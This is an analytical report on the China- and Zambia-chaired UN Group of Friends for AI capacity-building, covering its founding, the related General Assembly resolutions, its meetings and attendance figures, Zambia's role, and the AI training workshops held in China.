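# The UN Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building

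## What the group is and how it was founded

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building is an informal group of United Nations member states that promotes help with artificial intelligence for developing countries. It first met at UN headquarters in New York on 3 December 2024. China and Zambia co-chair the group, and their ambassadors to the UN, Fu Cong and Chola Milambo, co-chaired its May 2026 meeting, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). The group's stated aim is to help states use it as a platform and to work together on "the visions and actions set out for the AI capacity-building", according to the description of UN Web TV's recording *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*. Those visions and actions come from a Chinese government plan.

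"Group of friends" is a common UN term for a group that member states form on their own to promote a topic, without a treaty or a General Assembly decision. The members can meet, invite speakers, agree on a common position and have one member read it out. The group cannot adopt a UN resolution, spend the UN's budget or bind any state, including its own members.

The United Nations' press release *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* (1 July 2024) shows how such groups work in practice. In a debate on the responsibility to protect (the principle that states must shield populations from genocide and similar crimes), Croatia spoke for a group of friends that supports the principle, and Venezuela spoke for another that attacked it. Costa Rica then aligned itself with Croatia's statement. These statements did not change any country's legal obligations. China was already familiar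 with this kind of group. That same month, Fu spoke for a Group of Friends of the Global Development Initiative, another Chinese proposal, according to a caption in IISD's *Fu Cong, Permanent Representative of China to the UN* (2024).

Lingua Sinica reads the name more suspiciously, warning in the listing *Activity Type* that "friendship" in Chinese Communist Party diplomacy generally carries an expectation that the friend will accommodate China's core interests. That may well be true of Chinese diplomacy in general, but the name is weak evidence that it applies to this group, since Croatia's group uses the same label.

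AI capacity-building means helping countries, mostly developing ones, gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use, develop and govern AI. Suppose a health ministry wants software that flags tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It can buy a licence abroad, but to test whether the software works on its own patients, it needs local X-rays, computers, and trained doctors and engineers. It also needs a regulator with the knowledge to refuse a bad product. Help with any of these is capacity-building. The UN Secretary-General warned in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) that countries without such help risk becoming mere consumers of technology that others design, or suppliers of resources for it.

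### The Chinese initiative of October 2023

Chinese officials trace the group to a speech by President Xi Jinping. On 18 October 2023, he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). International Business Times noted that the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China the day before. The dispute over chips was already a year old, and parts of the Initiative's text bring it to mind, though one day was too short for the Initiative to have been a reply to the new limits.

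The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", but names no country. The rest covers eleven proposals, including respect for national sovereignty, prudence with military AI, risk-based testing, protection of personal data, and human control of AI systems.

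In the Initiative's eleventh and last paragraph, which covers help for developing countries, the Chinese government calls for a greater voice for these countries, for equal rights and equal rules, and for assistance to narrow the gap in AI and in the ability to govern it. It also supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. In 2026 China founded a treaty body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Initiative was also circulated as United Nations document A/78/565, which makes it easy for diplomats to cite but does not mean that other states have approved it.

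Capacity-building was one of many items in the 2023 Initiative, but nine months later it was the whole subject of China's resolution in the General Assembly. One reason is probably that most UN members are developing countries, and hardly any government would want to vote against helping them. The full Initiative, with its lines on sovereignty and coercive measures, would have met much more resistance in the Assembly.

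### Two resolutions in four months

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (78/265). More than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and Associated Press' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* lists China among its co-sponsors. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024, 78/311). It adopted both without a vote, which means that no state objected strongly enough to ask for one.

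The American and Chinese-led resolutions overlap more than talk of a contest suggests. AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49*, a machine-generated summary of the American text, lists capacity-building and closing AI divides among the resolution's aims. The Chinese-led text, resolution 78/311, reaffirms the American one, borrows the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and refers repeatedly to human rights. The American resolution, adopted in March, puts more emphasis on what AI systems should be like and on human rights in their design and use, while the Chinese-led one, adopted in July, puts more on who has access to them. Both concern development, and resolution 78/311 expressly excludes military AI.

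Most of the requests in resolution 78/311 go to governments. The Assembly encourages them to include AI capacity-building in their national development plans and to invest in it. Developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", should also exchange policies, train people, set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which means that no owner of a technology has to hand it over. The Assembly further encourages states to hold training courses, seminars and workshops, to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI, to counter algorithmic bias, and to take account of many languages in the training data for large language models.

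The Assembly asks the UN's own agencies for research, mapping of needs, progress reports and assistance suited to each country. It provides no new money, so the agencies are to do this within their existing "mandates and resources". It calls on the UN system to enhance cooperation, including through "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives", and supports a central, coordinating role for the UN in international development cooperation. The only firm task is the Secretary-General's, who must report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity-building. The resolution doesn't mention a group of friends, though its wording on voluntary frameworks leaves room for one. The idea for the group came later from China.

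In paragraph 6, the Assembly asks the international community for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" at every stage in the life of an AI system, provided that the system is safe, secure and trustworthy. According to *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, an article in the state-run China Daily, Fu quoted this to the Assembly as "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", without the condition about safe and trustworthy systems. The omission matters because a government subject to export controls can read "non-discriminatory" as a rebuke to those who impose them, while a government that restricts chips on security grounds can answer that the paragraph covers only systems that are safe and secure. The paragraph mentions neither chips nor export controls, which probably made it easier for both Beijing and Washington to put their names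 to it.

The United States co-sponsored the resolution, according to both China Daily and Bloomberg (2024), whose article called the resolution non-binding and "largely symbolic". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, gave the number of co-sponsors as 143, and China Daily repeats the figure. This total is less certain than US co-sponsorship because it comes from Chinese sources and the adopted text does not list sponsors. Zambia was involved before the group was founded, as one of the original sponsors named on the UN General Assembly's printed draft, along with Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and others.

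### The September meeting and the Action Plan

China and Zambia first appeared together as hosts on 25 September 2024, at a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building in New York during the General Assembly's annual general debate. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* lists the meeting's aims as improving member states' understanding of AI, narrowing AI divides and sharing the technology's benefits equally. The president of Serbia, a senior Indonesian minister and Zambia's technology minister, Felix Mutati, attended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024) reports that high-level representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations took part.

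Wang used the occasion to announce China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Near the end of the speech, he also said that China proposed a group of friends "to better implement the Resolution and the Action Plan" and welcomed all countries to join. He did not mention Zambia when he proposed the group. Later Chinese accounts credit both countries. In *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony*, Ma (2025) told workshop participants that the two countries had "jointly initiated" the group. The September 2024 speech supports a narrower claim, that China proposed the group and Zambia helped to launch it.

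The *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has five "visions" for what all countries should work towards and ten actions that China offers to take. The ministry lists the visions and actions separately, but in his speech Wang pairs nine of the actions with a vision. The remaining action, on climate and biodiversity, fits most naturally under the second vision.

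| Vision | Chinese actions |
|---|---|
| AI and digital infrastructure | Build AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries |
| AI in industry and the wider economy ("AI Plus") | Develop models and applications for health care, farming, education, manufacturing and poverty reduction; use AI for climate and biodiversity; set up an international cooperation platform and open-source communities |
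| AI literacy and training | Run short and medium-term programmes; hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025; spread AI knowledge among the public |
| Data security and diversity | Develop language and data resources; improve data infrastructure |
| Safety, reliability and controllability | Exchange policies and share practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation |

In eight of the ten actions, China says only that it is "ready to" do something with others. In the other two, both about training, it says it "will" do something. The only promise with a number and a date is to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. There is no budget. China's vision for safety includes joint risk assessment of AI research and applications, and common standards under the UN that take account of developing countries' interests, but in the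 action on safety it offers only to share policies and technical practices and to address risks jointly with others.

A group of friends can advance only some of this work. Its meetings are suited to exchanging policies and testing practices, sharing experience with open-source AI, telling governments about training places and finding participants for them. A joint laboratory or a new data centre needs somebody to pay for it, own it and sign a contract, which an informal circle of diplomats cannot do, although two governments may start talks at a meeting that lead to a contract elsewhere.

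In a letter on 15 October, Fu (2024) asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the plan as an Assembly document and said China had drawn it up to implement resolution 78/311. As with the Initiative a year before, this put a Chinese text into the UN's records without anyone else having to agree to it.

The third text behind the group, the Global Digital Compact, came from a wider set of states than the first two. UN member states adopted this agreement on digital cooperation and AI three days before the September meeting. In the *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, Amina Mohammed called it the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI. Under it, she said, governments support networks and partnerships for AI capacity-building in developing countries and commit themselves to an international scientific panel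 on AI. Mohammed thanked China and Zambia for the meeting and urged states to form partnerships "in line with the Global Digital Compact". Her prepared text doesn't mention the Action Plan or a group of friends. The omission means little, because Wang was only announcing them that day, but the message does show that the UN's leadership wanted such partnerships to follow the Compact.

### The launch in December 2024

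The first meeting took place ten weeks later, on 3 December 2024, according to the United Nations' transcript listing, *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). UN Web TV describes the meeting as a follow-up to resolution 78/311, the Global Digital Compact and the Action Plan, without distinguishing between them. Every member state had a chance to object to the resolution and the Compact, but China wrote the Action Plan alone. The "visions and actions" in the group's stated aim are the Action Plan's terms, so a state that joins because it supported the resolution also joins a forum for a Chinese programme. *China strives to facilitate global sharing of benefits from AI development* (He Yin, 2024), an article for the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, calls the group "a key component in advancing the action plan".

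Fu opened the meeting with a senior official from Zambia's finance ministry, whose name differs between press reports. The Zambian official asked all parties to back the group and support the UN's role in AI governance. Fu called for fairness, multilateralism and an open, non-discriminatory environment in which all nations can develop AI. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* interprets "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" as terms China uses to promote state-centred regulation as an alternative to norms that stress individual rights or Western leadership. This interpretation has some support in Wang's September speech, in which he warned against judgments based "solely on one's own values". It fits the Assembly's resolution less well, because the resolution, which had China as its lead sponsor, repeatedly ties capacity-building to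 human rights.

Fu also told the meeting that high-quality AI development needs robust security guardrails and, as China Daily quotes him, that "AI must always be under human control". The quoted phrase appears in nearly the same words in the 2023 Initiative and in Wang's September speech, where it describes China's policy for its own AI. Fu's reported remarks contain no proposal for how governments would secure such control, and UN Web TV's description of the group's aims does not mention safety. Safety is part of the group's work through the fifth vision of the Action Plan, which includes it as a subject on which states might compare their methods.

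Representatives of more than 80 countries attended, according to the Chinese press. China Daily lists Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, the United States, France and the United Kingdom among them. The office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy also sent someone. American and British attendance is notable for a Chinese project at a time of open rivalry over chips, but attending commits a government to very little, and diplomats often go to such meetings just to hear what others are planning. The UN's recording runs to just under 80 minutes, less than a minute per delegation, so most of them can only have listened.

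## Who takes part and what the meetings in New York do

The group's only certain members are its co-chairs, China and Zambia. There appears to be no public membership list, charter or budget, and no public record of a secretariat. UN Web TV's description of the first meeting gives the co-chairs and the aims but no other countries. A group of friends can reveal its members when one state reads a statement on behalf of others it names, but the published accounts of this group's meetings mention no such statement.

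Governments can attend the meetings without joining the group. China Daily reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and France sent representatives to the launch. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica spoke at a meeting in May 2025. There is no evidence that any of these five countries is a member. The figure usually given for the launch, "more than 80 countries", is the number of countries represented there. It is also unclear what joining would involve, since no account describes an application, a vote or a duty for members. Because anyone can attend, a government probably gains little from formal membership beyond showing its support for China and Zambia.

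The two countries' UN missions organise the meetings with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body of scientific societies. CAST co-organised the May 2025 meeting, and its international department supported the next one, according to CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026). CAST also brings speakers, who in 2026 included two senior Chinese scientists and the head of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI school. CAST calls all three its consultants to the UN. Luo Hui, who spoke for CAST at both meetings, is executive secretary of its Communist Party leadership group, so CAST is not independent of the Party. Most of the experts named in accounts of the two meetings are Chinese, so delegates hear much more about Chinese practice than about any other country's.

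### The questionnaire and the meeting of May 2025

In April 2025, four months after the launch, China and Zambia sent a questionnaire to the wider UN membership and to international organisations, asking what they thought of the group and expected from it. Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reported "a lot of feedback" and promised that China would hold regular activities based on it. Neither the questions nor the replies appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many governments answered, whether they wanted computing power, money or training, or whether the group's later programme closely reflects their replies.

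Fu was speaking on 6 May 2025 at a side event of the STI Forum, the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation for its development goals, which opened the next day. The event was scheduled for 75 minutes, according to *From Divide to Synergy* (United Nations, 2025), the summary filed with the UN. Zhang's *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (2025), a China Daily article, gives the fullest account of who spoke. The speakers were Luo, the co-chairs Fu and Milambo, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, and the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. The ambassadors of Pakistan, Zimbabwe, Indonesia and Russia spoke in the discussion. Pakistan's ambassador praised DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's family of AI models, as an opportunity for developing countries to work together.

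The most concrete item was a training scheme for African engineers. Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, told delegates that the federation had run a first five-day course on AI for working engineers in Kenya that March. The goal is to train more than 100,000 engineers in Africa within ten years, or over 10,000 a year, which is far beyond the scale of one pilot course. Gong asked for more help from global institutions, particularly the ITU, whose deputy head also spoke that day. A meeting like this can be useful by putting people with projects in front of potential supporters. But the scheme belongs to the engineering federation, and Zhang does not report any pledge in response to Gong's request.

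The filed summary lists seven issues:

- AI and engineering training for Africa
- the digital transformation of traditional industries
- open-source AI and the developers who use it
- diversity in AI development
- China's own work on inclusive AI in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania)
- ways to improve international cooperation
- the role of the UN

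It then makes five recommendations. The first four are for countries to respect developing countries' equal right to develop and use AI, hold more practical exchanges, share resources through open dialogue, and bring scientists and engineers closer together. The fifth is to use AI "to bridge ancient wisdom with modern innovation" on platforms where civilisations share their perspectives. None of the five includes a sum of money, a date or a responsible body.

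Two of the five, on equal rights and practical exchanges, repeat phrases from Fu's opening remarks almost word for word. China had settled on them before any delegate spoke. The organisers very probably wrote the summary, and nothing suggests that the states present negotiated it. It is therefore better evidence of what China wanted from the meeting than of what Pakistan or Costa Rica wanted.

### The meeting of May 2026

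The group's next known meeting in New York was on 5 May 2026, again on the eve of the STI Forum. UN Web TV's recording, *AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building*, runs almost two and a half hours, about twice the time set aside in 2025. According to its description, the meeting was to support resolution 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact. The description of the launch had also listed China's Action Plan. The omission may be accidental, but it leaves the meeting with a stated purpose based only on texts adopted by the UN's members.

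In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". He urged countries to apply AI across their industries and public services, promote open-source technology, and cooperate on computing power, data and talent. He also wanted the group to help advance two new UN bodies: the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence about AI for member states, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and other participants.

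Milambo warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the distance between rich and poor economies, according to *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026). He also told the meeting that capacity-building "is not a transfer, it is a partnership".

China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, presented China as a source of open technology. By his figures, China accounts for about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents. He also said its open-source communities have developed more than 170,000 multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) and support over 20 million developers. These figures measure the size of China's industry, not how much of its technology reaches other countries. A university in Lusaka can download an open model for free but still needs computers to run it, and computing power was one of the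 gaps on Milambo's list. Chen also mentioned everyday uses such as AI tutoring in secondary schools and diagnostic tools, according to the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN's *ZAMBIA REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO INCLUSIVE AI CAPACITY-BUILDING AT UN EVENT* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called for international cooperation to rest on three pillars: policy, science and capacity-building. CAST's account gives no further detail, but he was probably referring to the Global Dialogue for policy and the Scientific Panel for science, which would leave capacity-building as the pillar a group like this one could support. Luo wanted the group to move from "framework consensus" to "sector-specific deep dives". The expert talks that followed were rather broad for that aim, covering topics from engineering to disaster prevention and "deep space computing".

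The only plan with a date was a workshop in Zhejiang, China, at the end of the month, held with the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). Zhang writes of planned regional workshops "in Africa and the Asia-Pacific", but Fu's text includes only one workshop, in China, on AI in those two regions. Fu added that the co-chairs would seek more input from member states and "mobilize more resources", without saying how much or from whom.

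### How many meetings, and how many countries

Fu also told the May 2026 meeting that the group had held four open meetings in the two years since its establishment, but the group was then seventeen months old, and UN pages and press reports show only three meetings, including that one. An undated UN transcript page has the same description as UN Web TV's summary of the May 2026 meeting, so it probably doesn't record a fourth.

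Fu may have counted the high-level meeting that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China and Zambia co-hosted in September 2024. That would bring the total to four and the group's age a little closer to two years. No source confirms this, and the group was only a proposal that day. If Fu didn't count the meeting at which he was speaking, one meeting is still unaccounted for.

No further group meeting in New York appears in public reports up to early December 2026. The closest event was a briefing at UN headquarters on 31 July, where Gill and a Zambian diplomat spoke (China Daily, 2026). But the Chinese mission organised the briefing, it was about that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the article does not mention the group.

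Attendance at the group's meetings seems to have fallen, though the figures for May 2025 are inconsistent. *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025), from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), gives one total for countries and international organisations together. *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the same number for countries alone and adds the organisations to it. For May 2026, Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026) has the same figures as CAST.

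| Meeting | Reported attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | More than 80 countries besides the co-chairs | China Daily |
| 6 May 2025 | Over 100 people from more than 70 countries and international organisations | CAST |
| 6 May 2025 | More than 70 countries, and international organisations as well | CGTN |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 120 people from more than 50 countries and international organisations | CAST, Xinhua |

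All of these figures come from an organiser or from Chinese state media, and there is no published sign-in sheet to check them against. The later totals also include organisations, such as the ITU and an engineering federation, which makes the fall in the number of countries look smaller than it was. If "more than 50" means between 51 and 59, at least twenty fewer countries attended in May 2026 than in December 2024.

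Lower attendance after the launch does not necessarily mean the group is shrinking. Launches attract curious visitors, and both later meetings were side events in a busy week for diplomats. More people came in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests larger delegations or more invited experts. China Daily counted more than 70 countries and international organisations at the July briefing, so governments were still interested in Chinese plans for AI. The totals do not show how senior the visitors were, whether the same countries keep returning, or what they did afterwards. CGTN names six countries at the 2025 meeting (Russia, France, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia), and China Daily listed all six at the launch, but both lists are incomplete.

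### Safety on the agenda

The seven issues and five recommendations of May 2025 are about access, exchange and cooperation. None concerns severe risks from AI, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or systems that escape human control. Zimbabwe's ambassador came closest of the reported speakers to raising such risks, by stressing ethical human oversight, along with jobs and skills, in the discussion. In May 2026, Fu's prepared remarks did not mention testing AI systems or preventing their misuse. The talk on disaster prevention was about using AI against disasters.

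The clearest gap between resolution 78/311 and the published accounts of the two meetings is on open-source AI. The resolution mentions both its benefits and its risks. The topic came up at both meetings, but the accounts cover only the benefits. Those benefits are large for a country that cannot afford to license a model or train its own. The main risk is that nobody can recall a model once its files are public, and users can remove its safeguards.

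These accounts are short compared with the long recording of the 2026 meeting, so a delegate may well have raised severe risks from the floor without CAST or China Daily reporting it. The accounts do show that the organisers did not make safety a theme at either meeting.

A forum on capacity-building can reasonably leave some topics out, and governments can discuss severe risks in the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But the Action Plan covers safety testing, so a session on how to test an imported model before a ministry buys it would suit the group well.

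Safety came up at the Chinese mission's briefing in July, which was not a meeting of the group. Asked about regulation, Fu said that too much of it stifles innovation but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to AI's dangers, China Daily reports. Gill listed safety among the Secretary-General's concerns, along with capacity and sustainability. Neither is reported to have proposed a safety measure.

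### Zambia as co-chair

At the 2025 meeting, Milambo argued that AI training is of little use on its own and has to fit a country's wider digital strategy and development priorities, according to Zhang. At the 2026 meeting, he called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN. He also travelled to Beijing as co-chair to speak at the opening of a training workshop, according to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*. Zambia has a visible part in the group, but it is hard to tell how much it decides. Fu said in 2025 that China would hold the regular activities he promised, and most of the published material comes from the Chinese side.

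Zambia's most pressing request is for computing power, which the group cannot supply. At the July briefing, Moses Jeres, a counsellor at Zambia's UN mission, called it the binding constraint for most African countries. He placed more weight on the commitments about access to computing power made in Shanghai, where Zambia had also signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's new AI organisation. Brilliant Habeenzu, the permanent secretary of Zambia's technology ministry, also mentioned that signature when praising China's role in an interview with Chinese state radio (丁, 2026, *中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享*). The published interview does not mention the group.

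Meanwhile, Zambia gets Chinese equipment and training through direct deals. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE are already involved in its digital networks, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia, China deepen digital ties*. Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership* reports that Huawei has a memorandum with the government's Smart Zambia Institute to help bring AI to public services in all 25 ministries and to jointly invest in a national data centre so that critical data can stay in the country.

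Two training projects followed in Zambia in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October, Mulungushi University in central Zambia became home to an AI-focused Confucius Institute, one of the Chinese-sponsored centres that usually teach language and culture. Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Africa but gives no student numbers or syllabus. A week later, Huawei launched a programme for officials in Lusaka that covers national AI strategy, large language models, data centres and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). Xinhua credits neither project to the group, so they do not count as its results, though sharing the chair may help relations between the two countries.

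In August 2026, as Zambia and China opened talks on AI infrastructure, skills and locally tailored applications, senior Zambian officials set conditions to protect their country's sovereignty, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*. Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer, said in ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* that sovereignty in public-sector AI means every system must fit the national digital architecture, protect the country's control over its data and be secure by design. He also called dependence on outside technical expertise "a form of digital sovereignty risk".

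A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson used the same vocabulary in October, saying that China respects every country's digital sovereignty and its right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Musenge's version of sovereignty is more demanding because it applies to any foreign supplier, including Chinese ones. A data centre in Zambia keeps the data under Zambian law, but the dependence he described remains if only Huawei's engineers can maintain the centre. Huawei's courses could reduce that dependence by training local staff, but they could also leave officials knowing one company's products and little about the alternatives.

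How well such conditions work depends on the officials who enforce them. In *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects*, a policy brief covering the last two presidencies, Li (2026) argues that the change of government gave civil servants more room for manoeuvre in handling these projects, but that the gains were limited. Fieldwork from 2023, published by the Georgetown Africa-China Initiative, suggests this was partly because ministries had poor project records and passed little knowledge to one another, and because the government had removed or replaced many of the people who knew how to deal with Chinese suppliers. Other governments that buy from the same companies could teach Zambia something about contracts and oversight, and a group of friends is an easy place to share that experience. But procurement was not among the seven issues of May 2025, and no published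 account of the 2026 meeting mentions it.

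## The training workshops in China

The group's main practical activity is a series of short courses in China, mostly for government officials from developing countries. China has run four numbered "Workshops on AI Capacity Building" since September 2024, and UN DESA organised a similar course in Hangzhou in May 2026. Fu credits several of these courses to the group, but the first took place before the group existed.

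| Dates | Place | Host | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 September 2024 | Shanghai | China and the UN | Nearly 40 countries |
| 12–17 May 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | China's foreign ministry | 37 people from 35 countries |
| Six days from 20 October 2025 | Shanghai | East China Normal University | 20 countries, or slightly more |
| Five days in late May 2026 | Hangzhou | UN DESA with the Chinese government | About 20 invited officials (planned) |
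| 7–12 September 2026 | Peking University, Beijing | Chinese government | More than 30 countries; one report gives 37 |

The first workshop opened three weeks before China proposed the group and three months before the group first met. China and the UN organised it jointly, according to SHEITC's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), a notice from the city's economy and information technology commission. China Daily's *China and UN collaborate on AI capacity building at Shanghai workshop* (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening and that Fu attended. The figure of nearly 40 countries comes from *China, UN aim to bridge global AI development gap through capacity building* (2024), an article in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. There seems to be no public count of participants. Ma (2024), in *Enhancing AI Capacity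 Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, promised them expert lectures, seminars, site visits and "dialogues with business leaders". Later workshops had much the same mix but lasted six days instead of four.

The second workshop drew 37 representatives from 35 developing countries, according to Zhao's *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (2025). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025) reports participants from "nearly 40 countries and regional organizations", probably a looser count of the same group. The week included a keynote lecture by Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, and visits to companies that use AI in education, travel and health care. According to Ma, the UN's digital technology office sent experts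 for the whole programme.

### Six days in Shanghai

No full timetable is public for any of the workshops, but accounts of the third, in October 2025, describe some of its activities. Participants heard speeches at East China Normal University from the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, a vice-mayor of Shanghai and the university's president. Lectures by experts, including Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, were scheduled to follow, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). The programme also included cultural activities and visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, according to the Shanghai government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025).

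The visitors spent the Thursday at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025), an article for CGTN, lists officials from Indonesia, Pakistan, Egypt, Zambia, Brazil and Kazakhstan among them. The institute's director invited the visitors to take part in WAICO, which was then still a Chinese plan. Chinese technology companies presented products for several industries, and the visitors discussed their countries' needs and possible cooperation.

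After such a week, a health official could know what hospital software exists, have seen some of it running and have met the people who sell it. That is of some use to a ministry with no AI staff. But the visitors work for governments that may become customers, and the companies in Bi's account are all Chinese. None of the accounts mentions practical exercises, a final assessment, or sessions on comparing suppliers, testing a product before buying it or writing a contract. Six days is too short to train an engineer, so the realistic aim is a better-informed official with some useful contacts.

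The Hangzhou workshop was designed to be closer to a regulator's daily work. Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*, which draws on the concept note, describes a five-day study tour for about 20 senior officials. They were to review regulatory frameworks, study how government bodies coordinate their work on AI, and visit some of the Chinese institutions that do this. Other topics included small businesses, poverty reduction and how to make countries' rules compatible. In the UN's *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, Li Junhua, who heads UN DESA, said the workshop was needed because very few countries have a regulatory framework for the ethical use of AI in public administration. There seems to be no published account of how the week went, so this paragraph describes only what was planned.

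### Whose workshops they are

In May 2026, Fu told the group's meeting in New York that "our Group" had organised three workshops in China. But Tsinghua organised the second, and China's foreign ministry hosted it. Milambo did speak at its opening as the group's co-chair, and Ma told the participants that many of their countries were members. In its notice on the third workshop, the ministry described it as a step in carrying out resolution 78/311 and the Action Plan, and did not mention the group.

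The fourth workshop looks even more like a Chinese government programme. Two months earlier, Xi had promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, presented the workshop as a prompt start on that promise, Xinhua reported. In the reported remarks, Mao mentioned the Action Plan and WAICO, but not the group.

It is also unclear whether the group co-hosted the Hangzhou workshop. Fu announced that it would do so with UN DESA. In his message, Li Junhua thanked the Chinese government, Zhejiang Province, Zhejiang University and "all our partners", which could include the group but doesn't name it. Digital Watch describes a partnership between UN DESA and the Government of China.

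China can also run such courses without the group. Its science ministry hosted a two-week course in Shanghai in April 2026 for 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan University. China Daily's *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training in Shanghai* (2026) describes a 15-day course on AI in industry that June for experts from ten countries. Neither account mentions the group. Both courses lasted more than twice as long as the numbered workshops.

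In practice, therefore, the Chinese government runs the numbered series and chooses the university, the speakers and the companies. The group probably helps by publicizing the workshops among the UN missions in New York and by linking them to a UN resolution. The Action Plan promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The series had reached only three by then, and the first took place before China announced the plan, so China must have counted other courses if it kept the promise.

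### Two totals that do not fit

Fu has given two totals for the workshops, a year apart. They differ in more than the number of people.

| | 6 May 2025 | 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai | Three workshops in China |
| Organiser | China | The group |
| Counted from | The resolution of July 2024 | The group's founding |
| People | Over 180 participants | Nearly 200 representatives of member states |
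| Countries | More than 40 | Not given |

When Fu gave the first total, only one of the numbered workshops had taken place. The "second", in Beijing, opened six days later. He may have included it in advance, although he used the past tense and called both seminars "productive". The number of countries fits this explanation quite well, because nearly 40 at the first and 35 at the second, with many at both, could easily come to a little over 40.

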